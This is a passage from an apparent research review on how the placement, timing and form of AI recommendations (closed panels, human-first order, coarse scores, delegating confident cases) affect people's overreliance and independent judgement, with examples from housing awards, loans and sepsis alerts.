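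In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that overreliance is often a strategic choice, though not necessarily a conscious one. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer or accept it unchecked. Each option takes some effort and time and offers some benefit in accuracy, money or professional pride, and people tend towards the one that seems most worthwhile.

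This account helps explain why people check accurate AI less. Suppose a worker takes two minutes to check a housing file and always catches any mistake. On average, she spends eight minutes per mistake found if the AI is wrong on a quarter of files, and 200 minutes if it is wrong on one in 100. At the lower error rate, she might reasonably stop checking small awards but still check those where a mistake could make someone homeless.

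Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people, who had to pick a maze's true exit from four options. A simulated AI was right 80 percent of the time. The first study varied maze size and whether people saw only the AI's answer or also its path highlighted on the maze. When people saw only the answer, they overrelied on the AI more in medium mazes than in easy ones. The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the hard mazes, which measured 50 squares by 50, but made no notable difference in the smaller ones.

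A small maze is quick to solve without help, so a highlighted path saves little work. On a large one, following the path is much easier than searching for the exit. In other studies, overreliance fell further when the explanation was easier to understand, and also fell when people earned more for correct answers.

The mazes were a favourable test because the AI's wrong paths always went through a wall, so anyone who followed the path could see the mistake. A wrong award of 600 has no such visible flaw. The recommendation was also on the screen throughout, so these studies concern the effort of checking it rather than its position, visibility or timing.

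On this account, hiding a recommendation in a panel only slightly changes how much effort each option takes. The added click and typing may be enough to make her solve an easy file alone. But on a file with three debts and a missing bank statement, opening the strip and copying the number still takes far less effort than working out the award. This is another reason to expect little protection on difficult files, unless the panel also makes checking easier, perhaps by linking the 600 to the lines in the landlord's letter that support it.

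### What interruptions cost

Moving advice to a secondary panel may still be worthwhile if the alternative is a pop-up that people have stopped reading. For *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, Khan and Schnipper (2026) interviewed 22 people at a Boston hospital who receive, design or oversee alerts. Their introduction cites alarming figures from earlier research, though these look rather different in the original studies: about 100 alerts a day for each critical care patient; 53,106 interruptive alerts a month in one health system, taking about 71 hours of staff time; and up to 96 percent of alerts ignored.

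The figure of 100 a day refers to passive alerts, not pop-ups. These are mostly abnormal laboratory values that the record marks without interrupting anyone. The study that Khan and Schnipper cite for the figure found about 64 a day per patient, or about 165 when counting repeats of the same value across several commonly used screens.

The monthly figures come from *Evaluating the Impact of Interruptive Alerts within a Health System* (Elias, Peterson and colleagues, 2019), which timed pop-ups at Duke University's hospitals and clinics over 17 months. It reported 53,103 alerts a month for hospital inpatients, on which staff spent 3,524 minutes, or about 59 hours. Khan and Schnipper's figure of 71 hours equals the total time for all alerts multiplied by 73.6 percent, the inpatient share of alerts. That calculation overstates the inpatient time because staff closed inpatient alerts faster than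 outpatient ones.

Even 59 hours is very little when spread over thousands of clinicians. The median clinician spent 49 seconds a month on inpatient alerts. The busiest 5 percent saw 41 percent of all alerts and spent about 13 minutes a month on them. Staff closed 67 percent of inpatient alerts in under three seconds, which may mean they recognised the message or didn't read it.

Elias and colleagues conclude that alert fatigue probably comes from the interruption rather than from the time spent on alerts. They stopped timing when the alert closed, so they didn't count the time a doctor needed to remember what she had been doing. They also left out drug-interaction alerts, which they couldn't time accurately. Still, a hospital that moves pop-ups into a panel probably won't save many hours just because staff no longer have to close them.

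The 96 percent is harder to trace because Khan and Schnipper cite six papers for it. It matches the top of the range in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies in which clinicians overrode between 46.2 and 96.2 percent of alerts. The same review found that assessors judged between 29.4 and 100 percent of overrides appropriate, so an override isn't always a mistake. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts by the primary care clinicians who overrode such alerts most often, and assessors judged 68.2 percent of them appropriate.

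Clinicians often know things that the software doesn't, for example that a patient has taken the same two drugs together for years. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* therefore cautions that reducing overrides may not reduce inappropriate overrides. The share of alerts ignored is a poor estimate of l in the break-even calculation, because it includes bad advice that people were right to reject.

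Organisations can still find it hard to get rid of pop-up alerts. A member of the information systems staff told Khan and Schnipper that an alert accepted even 20 percent of the time was "really good". Each month the hospital retired at most two of its thousands of alerts, partly because the committees that had asked for an alert were reluctant to lose it. Designers also couldn't be sure that staff would see a quieter display, because staff could reach the same information by so many routes.

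Calculations of the savings from an interruption can also leave out the time it takes. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* describes a hospital that required doctors to phone the laboratory to order a duplicate of certain tests. Doctors phoned to override only 3 percent of the alerts, and the hospital saved $183,586 over two years. The calculation covered materials and laboratory staff but not the time doctors spent on the phone.

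*Monitoring the Implementation of Tobacco Cessation Support Tools* found that clinicians saved no time by postponing a pop-up about smoking instead of completing it, partly because the pop-up came back. Clinicians also responded much more to the pop-ups than to non-interruptive alerts, as neurologists did in the Vanderbilt trial.

Displays that don't interrupt clinicians can still take up their attention. *Impact of Passive Laboratory Alerts on Navigating Electronic Health Records* tracked clinicians' eyes in 92 simulated reviews of intensive-care records, half of them with abnormal results flagged. With the flags, clinicians' eyes moved around the screen more and took longer to settle on an abnormal result. Clinicians spent about as long on the results as they did without flags, and were no better at identifying safety problems. An open sidebar full of coloured labels might have a similar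 effect, though this study concerned laboratory values rather than recommendations.

### Whether practice preserves skill

A panel might make up for some of the time it takes if deciding alone keeps people able to catch the AI's mistakes. Researchers can study this fairly directly in colonoscopy, because the software's worst mistake is failing to mark a growth, and finding that growth takes the same skill as finding one without the software.

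*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share in which doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4 percent in the three months before AI became part of routine work to 22.4 percent in the three months after. The study did not randomise patients, and a change in the season or in who came for examination could explain some of the fall.

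A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted the examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
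|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. After it was removed, neither group's rate differed significantly from its starting rate. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement, from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, almost disappeared once the analysis accounted for which doctor did each examination.

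The Norwegian result is reassuring about lasting harm, at least for the experienced doctors, but it doesn't refute the Polish one, because Pedersen and colleagues measured doctors' unassisted work after the AI was gone, while Budzyń and colleagues measured it while the doctors were using AI on other patients. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may be temporary. Among the inexperienced doctors, improvement from many months of ordinary practice could have concealed some loss, and three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

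A housing worker with a closed strip is more like the Polish doctors, since she has the AI for some files and not for others in the same week. But if she works out an amount before opening the strip, she practises on every file, unlike the doctors. Neither study tested that habit or the effect of moving the AI's advice.

Noti and Chen's results are somewhat encouraging. Their system gave advice only when it was likely to help, and it also helped people learn. But their software chose which cases people handled alone, whereas a worker with a closed strip chooses for herself. If she opens it whenever a file looks difficult, she will get the least practice on the files where the AI's mistakes are hardest to spot.

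## How does a secondary panel compare with other ways of protecting independent judgement?

A closed panel lets the housing worker choose whether to open it and whether to form her own view first. An office that doesn't want to depend on those choices can make her answer before she sees the recommendation, show the recommendation only when she disagrees with it, give her evidence instead of a recommendation, make the recommendation less precise, or let the AI settle some files without her.

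The experiments on these alternatives varied the timing, visibility or content of advice. None varied its position on the screen, and few included anything like a closed panel. Buçinca and colleagues compared on-demand advice with human-first order and found no significant difference. For the other alternatives, readers have to compare separate experiments on different tasks.

### Answering first

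Unlike a closed panel, human-first order guarantees that the worker has recorded an amount, say 750, before she sees the AI's 600. She can then keep her number or change it. The office has her first and final amounts for every file, so it can check how often the AI changes her mind and whether the change is an improvement, which it couldn't learn from a log of clicks on a closed panel.

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reports an early test of this order with professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists at the pet healthcare company Mars examined 40 X-rays of dogs and decided whether each of 33 possible findings was present. An AI model rated its confidence in each finding, and a red triangle marked those rated at 60 percent or more. Eleven of the radiologists saw the AI's output along with the X-ray. The other eight had to enter provisional diagnoses before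 seeing it, and could then revise them.

The final diagnoses matched the AI's on 91 percent of findings when radiologists saw its advice from the start and on 89 percent when they answered first (p = 0.04, one-sided). The gap looks small partly because most findings were absent from most X-rays, so almost anyone would agree with the AI most of the time. When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists reported it 71 percent of the time if they had seen the flag from the start and 65 percent if they had answered first.

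A sharper test is to compare findings that the model rates just below and just above the 60 percent cut-off. A finding rated at 59 percent is almost as likely to be real as one rated at 61 percent, but only the second gets a triangle.

| AI's confidence in the finding | Reported with always-shown advice | Reported with human-first order |
|---|---|---|
| 55–59% (no triangle) | 20% | 25% |
| 60–65% (triangle) | 48% | 40% |

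The triangle is associated with a jump of 28 points among people who saw the AI's answer early and 15 points among those who answered first. Even the 15 points probably overstate the triangle's influence. People who answered first added a flagged finding to their diagnoses only 47 times, or for roughly 4 percent of all flagged findings, so much of their jump was probably there before they saw a triangle. The difference between the two groups is a better guide to the effect of seeing the AI's answer early.

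The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses. Where they had initially disagreed with the AI, they changed about 5 percent. Answering first protected them from the AI's mistakes, but largely because they took so little notice of the AI.

The AI's advice was worth noticing because it was right on 94 percent of findings, compared with 91 percent for radiologists who were always shown the advice and 90 percent for those who answered first. Fogliato and colleagues separately analysed findings on which radiologists usually agree, where the correct answer is most certain. On these, radiologists who answered first were 4 points more accurate than those always shown the advice when the AI was wrong, and 2 points less accurate when it was right. If the AI was also right about 94 percent of the time on these findings, the gain from answering first would have to be more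 than 15 times the loss to break even, but it was about twice the loss.

The order also mattered less where a mistake would be most dangerous. The two groups' rates were 67 and 65 percent for flagged findings that need immediate care, and 76 and 65 percent for other flagged findings. Fogliato and colleagues made this comparison only after seeing their main results, but it is consistent with people checking advice more carefully when more is at stake.

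Answering first didn't noticeably slow the radiologists down. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray, but individual averages ranged from about one minute to over six, so a study of 19 people could easily have missed a difference. The radiologists who answered first still gave the AI a much lower rating for helping them work faster (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2). They found its advice useful on 17 percent of images, compared with 36 percent for the other group (p = 0.11). That gap was under 10 percentage points for the first five images and as large as 30 for the last five. People who think advice is useless may stop reading it, even if the software always displays it.

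One result suggests that people who answer before seeing the AI's advice become less open to other opinions. When radiologists reported a critical finding that the AI hadn't flagged, those who always saw its advice wanted a colleague's opinion in 22 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for those who had answered first. These rates are rough because some participants never asked for a second opinion. But a worker who opens a closed panel is still making up her mind, and may be more willing to listen than someone who gets advice after she thinks she has decided.

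*Anchor-In-The-Loop* (Suffel, 2026) describes an experiment that could help explain this reluctance. Participants make repeated forecasts in a task inspired by aviation, while the experiment varies the order of advice and whether they are warned about the AI's accuracy. People might disregard late advice because they have anchored on their own answer or because they think poorly of the AI, and the warnings should mainly affect the second cause. Suffel has published the design but no results.

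*Five Degrees of Separation* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2025) compared several procedures for combining doctors with AI in four settings. Human-first order was not the most accurate in any of them. Always-shown advice was the most accurate for reading electrocardiograms, at 82 percent. A procedure called displacement was the most accurate in the other three, at 87 percent for MRI scans, 89 percent for X-rays and 85 percent for endoscopy.

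Displacement removes the AI's advice from the doctor's screen altogether, rather than moving it to the side. She makes her diagnosis without seeing the AI's, and if the two differ, a second doctor judges the case and the majority decides. The AI can't anchor the first doctor because she has no panel to open. But displacement also adds a second doctor to the hard cases, and two doctors with an AI might well beat one doctor with an AI wherever the advice appears. To find out how much of the improvement comes from hiding the advice, a hospital would have to add a second doctor to the other procedures too.

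### Advice only on disagreement

A cheaper version has the same person take the second look. In Experiment 2, Kokje and colleagues had 86 people judge 120 pairs of faces. They judged 40 pairs without AI and 40 with the AI's advice always shown. For the other 40, they answered first, and if the AI disagreed, the software showed its verdict and let them change their answer.

With this arrangement, people got 93.2 percent of pairs right, slightly better than the 92.5 percent that the AI achieved alone. In the three experiments, this was the first design with which people's average accuracy exceeded the AI's, though Kokje and colleagues describe the improvement as marginal. It also wasn't significantly better than always-shown advice. Their percentages convert into mistakes per 1,000 pairs:

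| Type of mistake | Always-shown advice | Advice only on disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person wrong | 56 | 40 |
| AI wrong, person gave the same answer after seeing its verdict | 21 | 9 |
| AI wrong, person had already made the same mistake and saw no verdict | n/a | 19 |
| Total | 77 | 68 |

The AI alone would make 75 mistakes. The disagreement design did better because people were fairly selective about changing their answers. When the AI contradicts someone on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. People switched in 44 percent of these cases. Kokje and colleagues' figures imply that they switched about 59 percent of the time when the AI was right and 16 percent of the time when it was wrong. They were far more willing to reconsider than the veterinary radiologists, perhaps because they had no professional reputation for judging faces.

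Unlike a closed panel, this design can reach people who are confident and wrong. If the housing worker is sure that 450 is correct, she would still see a message that the AI recommends 600. The design also interrupts people fairly rarely. In the experiment, the verdict appeared for about 154 of every 1,000 pairs.

The third row of the table shows its weakness. When the AI was wrong, people had already made the same mistake in 25.6 percent of cases, so the software did not intervene, whereas only 10.6 percent of first answers were wrong when the AI was right. People tend to make mistakes on the same pairs as the model, so agreement between the two is less reassuring than it looks. Worse, participants knew that the software would intervene only if it disagreed, so they could tell when the AI had reached the same answer.

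When the AI got a pair wrong, people reached the right answer about 62 percent of the time with the disagreement design and 72 percent with always-shown advice. Kokje and colleagues report that this difference was significant, although each person saw only three such pairs with each design. An employer that adopted the disagreement design to catch the AI's mistakes might therefore catch fewer of them, even while its overall accuracy rose.

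The housing office would face an extra problem because its answers are amounts of money. The worker's number will rarely equal the AI's exactly, so the office has to decide how large a gap triggers a message. Suppose it chooses 100 and the right award is 900. If the worker and the model both leave out the same debt, she might enter 620 and the model 600, and no message would appear. A smaller threshold would produce more messages without solving this, since both could leave out the debt and reach the same amount. She might also learn to type a quick guess to see whether a message appears.

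### Evidence without a recommendation

Software can also help people decide without giving them an answer to copy. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which helps people weigh several hypotheses instead of recommending one. For a housing file, it might set out the evidence for an award of 600 and the evidence for 900, and leave the worker to choose. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) reports Miller's argument that recommendations fit poorly with how people make decisions and take control away from them.

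Zhang and colleagues describe a system of this kind that Lindvall and colleagues built for pathologists. It takes the pathologist to parts of an image that might contain a tumour, without revealing how confident the model is about each part. The designers set it to include doubtful areas, so if she finds no cancer in any of the parts it shows her, she can be fairly sure that the rest of the image is clear. The system helps her with searching, the slow part of the work, but she still makes the diagnosis herself.

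A closed panel gives no such help. The worker has only the file until she opens the panel, which then shows her the AI's recommendation. Zhang and colleagues make the same complaint about cognitive forcing in general, that it gives people no support while they form their independent judgement.

To compare the two kinds of support, they put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator. Each pilot dealt with three emergencies and chose an airport to divert to, using one of four versions of a tablet tool:

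- Baseline: a table of nearby airports with their weather, runways and distance, but no AI.
- Recommendations: the same table with up to three airports marked as the best choices once an emergency began, and possible problems highlighted in yellow or red.
- Continuous hints: the highlights without any recommendation, available during normal flight as well as in the emergency.
- Both: hints during normal flight, then recommendations in the emergency.

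The third emergency was designed to catch overreliance on the tool. Hamburg's airport closed because of a power cut, and the tool ranked Hanover, the usual alternative, first. But every other flight to Hamburg also needed somewhere to land, and Hanover was filling up. The tool did not account for traffic, and Zhang and colleagues had told the pilots that it ignored anything not in the table. They counted a pilot as overrelying if she chose Hanover without considering traffic.

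| Version | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the recommendations group differed significantly from the baseline (p = 0.02, one-sided), but this doesn't establish that removing recommendations reduces overreliance. The same test applied to the 6 pilots with recommendations and the 4 with hints gives a p of about 0.30, so the difference between those two groups could easily be chance. The lower count for the combined version is no stronger evidence.

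The tool never recommended Hanover to the four pilots in the hints group, but it may have steered them there partly by marking slightly wet runways in red at some of the other airports, including Berlin. Pilots knew that the runways were safe but found the colour hard to ignore. One said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good." Evidence can therefore steer people towards an answer that the software never recommends. An office that replaced the 600 with highlighted passages would have to worry about which passages it highlighted.

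Pilots who got hints without a recommendation didn't take longer to decide. In the first emergency, an engine failure, all three AI versions led to faster decisions than the baseline, and recommendations had no advantage over hints. Pilots who saw a recommendation had to check it, which used up much of the time it might have saved. In the second emergency, a passenger's heart attack, pilots with both kinds of support decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots with recommendations alone (p = 0.07). Many had already used the hints to plan where they would land in an emergency, so they only needed the recommendation to confirm their plan.

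In Benk and Miller's word puzzles, by contrast, people who explored evidence without a recommendation were the slowest, although their evidence threshold was close to that of people without AI. The difference may come from preparation, because the pilots could study the hints before they had anything to decide. A housing worker would not have that chance, because she first sees each file when she opens it.

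Seventeen of the pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, while eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful. Some suggested showing a recommendation only after the crew had decided. One compared this to a cockpit teamwork rule that the captain avoids naming a preferred airport before the first officer has spoken, because the first officer would probably just agree.

### Making the answer less precise

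A recommendation can stay in view but be less precise. If the housing software shows "500 to 700" instead of 600, the worker can't copy it into the field, which needs a single amount. The range might still anchor her. If the right award is 900, both ends of the range are too low, and 900 may seem more extreme to her than if she had seen no range.

Offering several options has a similar limit, as the pilots' third emergency shows. In the recommendations group, the tool marked up to three airports, but not Berlin, because the weather there was slightly worse. Seven of the eight baseline pilots chose Berlin, but none of the eight with recommendations did. The list left pilots some choice, but it seems to have drawn them away from the airport that nearly everyone chose without it. Another eight pilots had also used the hints during normal flight, and three of them chose Berlin, so early familiarity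 with the alternatives may have helped.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025; latest version August 2026) reports a much larger experiment on coarser scores. People recruited online decided whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true, and they could search the web. OpenAI's GPT-4o supplied a probability that each statement was true. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so that about 70 percent of the statements rated at 70 percent were true.

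When people saw the AI's exact probability that a statement was true, they classified 72.3 percent of statements correctly. When they saw only one of three values, 24, 57 or 81 percent, which amount to "probably false", "uncertain" and "probably true", they classified 72.5 percent correctly. Without any AI assessment, they classified 68.9 percent correctly.

Showing three levels thus kept all the measurable benefit of showing the exact probability, but it didn't make people think harder. They spent almost exactly as long on each statement, and consulted outside sources about as often, as they did with the exact probability. When they saw no AI assessment, they spent nearly 4 seconds longer, on top of about 45 seconds. A vaguer score may therefore not get an office's staff to do more of their own investigation.

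Other settings have given different results. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Dell'Acqua in which people made better decisions with a less precise AI, because the more precise one reduced their effort by nearly 40 percent. They also cite Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), who found that a plain two-way recommendation worked better than the full score. People in that study had no information that the AI lacked, so a more detailed score mostly gave them more chances to misjudge it. In the housing office, a worker who has spoken to the landlord has information the AI lacks, so the full score is more useful to her.

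Designers could also distort the score. People in the fact-checking experiment gave the AI too little weight, so showing 95 percent when the true figure is 85 might push them closer to the right answer. Agarwal and colleagues warn that the benefit may wear off once people learn that the numbers are exaggerated. A closed panel shows the unaltered score to anyone who opens it.

### Letting the AI decide some cases

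The same paper asks a more radical question, which is whether a person should see every case at all. Let x be the AI's probability that a statement is true, and let V(x) be the share of statements that people classify correctly when they see x. If the AI decides alone, it is right with probability x when it answers "true" and 1 − x when it answers "false", so its accuracy is the larger of the two. To get as many right answers as possible, the AI should decide alone whenever

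$$\max(x,\,1-x) > V(x)$$

A first experiment with 1,501 people provided the estimates of V. The three values used for the coarse score illustrate the rule:

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy if the AI decides | Estimated accuracy if a person sees the probability and decides | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% | AI |
| 57% | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 81% | 81% | 79% | AI |

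People and the AI are equally accurate at probabilities of about 33 and 69 percent, so the AI should decide every case outside that range. This method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how the software words it or the mix of cases behind it. The assumption lets designers predict the results of designs they haven't built. In a second experiment, the predictions were within 1.6 points of the actual results for all five designs, though people without AI did somewhat better than expected. Agarwal and colleagues think this is because statements the AI is confident about are also a little easier for people.

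When the AI classified the cases it was confident about and people classified the rest, 74.9 percent of the final classifications were correct if people could see its probability for them, compared with 73.3 percent for the AI alone. When the researchers hid the probability, accuracy was 74.7 percent, which wasn't significantly different from the result when people could see it. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the work rather than from showing people the AI's probability.

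These results are the strongest evidence against separating people from the recommendation. When the AI was confident, people already gave its assessment too little weight, and a panel that made them less likely to see it would presumably make this worse. When the AI was uncertain, hiding its assessment made almost no difference, so a panel would have helped little there either. The main problem was that people trusted themselves too much, which is the opposite of Yocco's worry. When participants said a statement was definitely false, it was true 29 percent of the time.

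Agarwal and colleagues also argue that collecting people's judgements and combining them with the AI's would gain little. They calculated that the best such combination could reach 75.3 percent accuracy on their data, close to the 74.9 percent from dividing the cases. This result may not apply to human-first order, because the judgements came from people who had already seen the AI's probability. People put in slightly more effort when they had no AI assessment, so judgements made before seeing one might contain more information that the AI lacks. The difference may be small, since the researchers estimate that the lost effort did little harm to accuracy. They didn't test human-first order, partly because people whose answers feed into a formula might exaggerate them to get their way.

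The paper partly answers the objection that this approach assumes an AI with a known, stable error rate and an employer that cares only about accuracy. The method needs calibrated probabilities, but a designer can recalibrate the AI as conditions slowly change. The method can also serve other goals, such as bringing people's own probability estimates closer to the truth, and can take account of effort, provided someone can measure the outcome.

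The strength of this reply depends on the workplace. Calibrating a model requires a sample of cases with known right answers. The fact-checking statements came with labels, but a housing office may never learn what the right award was. Sudden changes are also harder to handle than slow ones. If a new law altered the rules on arrears overnight, the model could be wrong with high confidence about hundreds of files before anyone recalibrated it, and nobody would check them because those are the files it decides alone. With a closed panel, a person would still work through each file.

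Some organisations also can't or won't let software make the final decision. Agarwal and colleagues accept this, but their results still don't favour hiding the advice, since people who decided every case were about 3.5 points more accurate when they saw the AI's probability. Putting the advice in a closed panel would probably lower accuracy by less than that, because a worker can open the panel when she is unsure, while participants who worked without the AI's assessment had no way to ask for it.

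The participants were also members of the public checking unfamiliar facts, for a bonus of 35 cents per correct answer. Trained staff with knowledge of their own would have a higher V, and the AI should then decide fewer cases. Better models have the opposite effect. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o, the best design would still send some statements to people, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything.

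Dividing the work also saves a lot of time. When the AI settled some statements and people judged the rest with its probability in view, they spent an average of about 20 seconds per statement, counting those the AI settled. They spent about 45 seconds per statement when they handled all of them. No other design here reduces the work as much, and a closed panel probably increases it.

| Design | Must the person judge before seeing advice? | Is the person sure to see the advice? | Added effort compared with always-shown advice |
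|---|---|---|---|
| Closed panel | No, she can open it first | No | A click, plus the work of deciding alone |
| Human-first order | Yes, though she can enter a careless answer | It always appears, but she may barely read it | A recorded answer for every case, with no measurable delay for the veterinary radiologists |
| Advice only on disagreement | Yes, with the same weakness | Only when it contradicts her | A recorded answer for every case and a second look at some |
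| Evidence without a recommendation | No, but she has no answer to copy | She sees evidence or hints, and no recommendation | Weighing the evidence, though pilots with hints were no slower than pilots with recommendations |
| Ranges, options or coarser scores | No | Yes, if they stay in view | Little for coarser scores, and some for choosing within a range |
| AI settles confident cases | No | Only in the cases left to her, if the office shows it | Less work overall, but someone must calibrate the AI and keep checking it |

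## When is a secondary panel the right choice, and how can a team test it?

Before it moves the 600 into a closed panel, the housing office should test how well its workers do without the AI. It can give them a few hundred old files with known answers. If they get most of these right, their judgement is worth protecting. If they mostly guess, closing the panel removes help they need and has little benefit.

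The worker also needs time to work out an amount alone, because someone in a hurry will probably open the strip first and copy the amount it shows. Missing a recommendation should do little harm, or a colleague should be able to fix the mistake before it reaches the tenant. The office should also want the worker to catch the AI's mistakes. If her main job is to explain awards to tenants or provide a signature the rules require, making a separate estimate takes time and serves little purpose.

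An office may meet these conditions for only some files. Its workers might judge ordinary rent arrears well but do badly when a tenant has income from abroad. The office could then put the recommendation in a closed panel for ordinary arrears and keep it in view for tenants with foreign income.

### Do panels suit experts better than novices?

Yocco advises using panels for experts and keeping recommendations in view for newcomers. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for this. It tested how people react when an AI sometimes withholds its advice.

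The researchers analysed results from 455 people recruited on Prolific, who each made eight decisions about personal finance, such as which credit card to choose. Every question had four or five options, two of them good. Everyone answered first, then saw the AI's response and could change their answer. One group got advice on all eight questions. For the other group, the software displayed "No advice available" on two questions chosen at random from the third to the sixth. On the last two questions, the AI always recommended a good option that the person hadn't picked, and the researchers counted how often people in each group switched to it.

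| Self-rated financial skill | Measure | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| High (115 people) | Accepted the advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| High (115 people) | Mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Lower (340 people) | Accepted the advice | 73.4% | 68.1% |
| Lower (340 people) | Mental burden (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

The effect of withholding advice differed significantly between confident and less confident people, both for acceptance (p = 0.016) and for burden (p = 0.024). The drop in acceptance among less confident people wasn't significant by itself. Among confident people, withholding advice seems to have prevented a drop in acceptance. When their first answers were wrong, acceptance fell over the experiment among those who always got advice, but not among those who sometimes got none.

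Wolczynski and colleagues say the confident group was more open because the burden was lighter, but they estimate that burden accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of a 15-point difference. In their model, withholding advice has almost no other effect. However, the model treats any other effect as the same for confident and less confident people, whose acceptance moved in opposite directions. People rated the burden only after the last question, so the ratings can't show whether the lighter burden came before the greater openness.

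The advice itself also complicates the comparison. On the two questions where one group got no advice, the AI told the other group to choose the alternative good option, even if they had already chosen a good one. Confident people may have tired of these pointless corrections rather than of advice in general. Among the confident people who always got advice, the researchers found no sign that those who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but this group was small.

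The study also tested missing advice and had no panel for workers to open. Having to decide on every file whether to open a closed panel may also be a burden. The study is therefore stronger evidence for giving confident staff less advice than it is for putting the same advice in a panel they have to open.

In the experiment, people's reactions depended on how skilled they thought they were, and their actual accuracy made no significant difference. The housing office might therefore learn from a questionnaire which workers would welcome a panel, but it would need the test on old files to learn which of them can manage with one.

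Another problem is that experts often ignore good advice, and a panel could make this worse. In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) reanalysed four studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then made a final diagnosis. When novices reading electrocardiograms got a recommendation without an explanation, they changed their diagnosis about one time in four, always to match the AI. Experts changed theirs less than one time in ten. On knee scans, radiologists who had made a mistake usually kept their diagnosis even when the AI's was right. All of these doctors answered before seeing the AI's advice, so the results can't show how they would have treated advice that was always in view. Still, hiding advice in a panel seems unlikely to help experts who already ignore it.

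There is little evidence about experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured whether people relied on AI when they should, and 20 of those studies used novices. Benk and Miller found that knowing more about the task didn't prevent a shift in people's evidence threshold, but their participants were lay people.

Job titles are also a poor guide to expertise. *Desired Characteristics of a Clinical Decision Support System for Early Sepsis Recognition* (Silvestri, Kmiec and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 15 hospital clinicians about warnings for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One clinician thought a warning would most help "the person who does not usually take care of these types of patients", such as a surgeon. Even a senior surgeon may be close to a novice at recognising sepsis, so it makes more sense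 to assign panels by someone's unaided accuracy on a particular kind of case than by seniority.

### A loan review

A closed panel might suit a hypothetical credit union where a self-employed plumber applies for a 20,000 loan to buy a van. The loan officer has his tax returns, his bank statements and a letter explaining that he broke his wrist and couldn't work for three months. The AI recommends declining the loan because its inputs include the drop in his income but not the letter.

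The officer reads the file, enters "approve" with a one-line reason, and then opens the panel, where the AI recommends "decline". Its explanation mentions the drop in income, which she has already considered, and a loan from another lender, which she had missed. She phones the plumber and learns that he will pay off that loan by selling his old van. She confirms the approval. If she had seen the AI's recommendation first, she might have read his letter as an excuse.

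This case meets most of the conditions. The officer can assess a borrower without help, she has three days to decide, and the credit union employs her partly to notice things the model can't detect. The case is weakest on the harm from a missed recommendation, since a bad loan could cost thousands. But the credit union doesn't send the money until the next day, so it can first check her decision against any recommendation she didn't open.

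The credit union should still work out whether the panel is worth the time. Suppose it tests the panel on 1,000 old applications, of which the AI got 800 right. Compared with always-shown advice, the panel raises officers' accuracy by 10 points on the 200 that the AI got wrong, which prevents 20 mistakes. It lowers their accuracy by 2 points on the other 800, which causes 16 mistakes, so officers make four fewer overall. If deciding alone adds two minutes per application, officers spend about 33 extra hours, or more than eight hours for each mistake avoided. That is probably worth the time for loans of 20,000 but not for loans of 300.

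### An urgent safety warning

A hospital doctor might be covering 60 patients at three in the morning when a model predicts that a man recovering from surgery is developing sepsis. His blood pressure has been falling for an hour, and he needs antibiotics soon. The doctor is on another floor and has no reason to open his record. If the warning is in a closed panel inside that record, she may not find it until morning.

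None of the reasons for using a panel apply here. The doctor can't form an independent judgement about a patient she isn't thinking about, there is little time, and a missed warning could kill him. Unlike the loan officer, who checks for things the software missed, the doctor needs the software to point out something she might overlook.

Even a pop-up in the man's record would fail, because she has to open the record to see it. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* describes software that instead pages particular people, such as a rapid response team. In this hospital, it could page the doctor and the man's nurse, then call a second doctor if neither responds within ten minutes.

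Clinicians may not want to be interrupted, even about sepsis. The clinicians Silvestri and colleagues interviewed agreed that unobtrusive warnings would be best, perhaps on the patient's summary page or as a flag beside an abnormal result. They disliked alerts they had to acknowledge before continuing. Their preferences came largely from experience with earlier sepsis alerts, which had gone off too often. One nurse, for example, didn't want a warning every time a patient's heart rate rose from getting out of bed.

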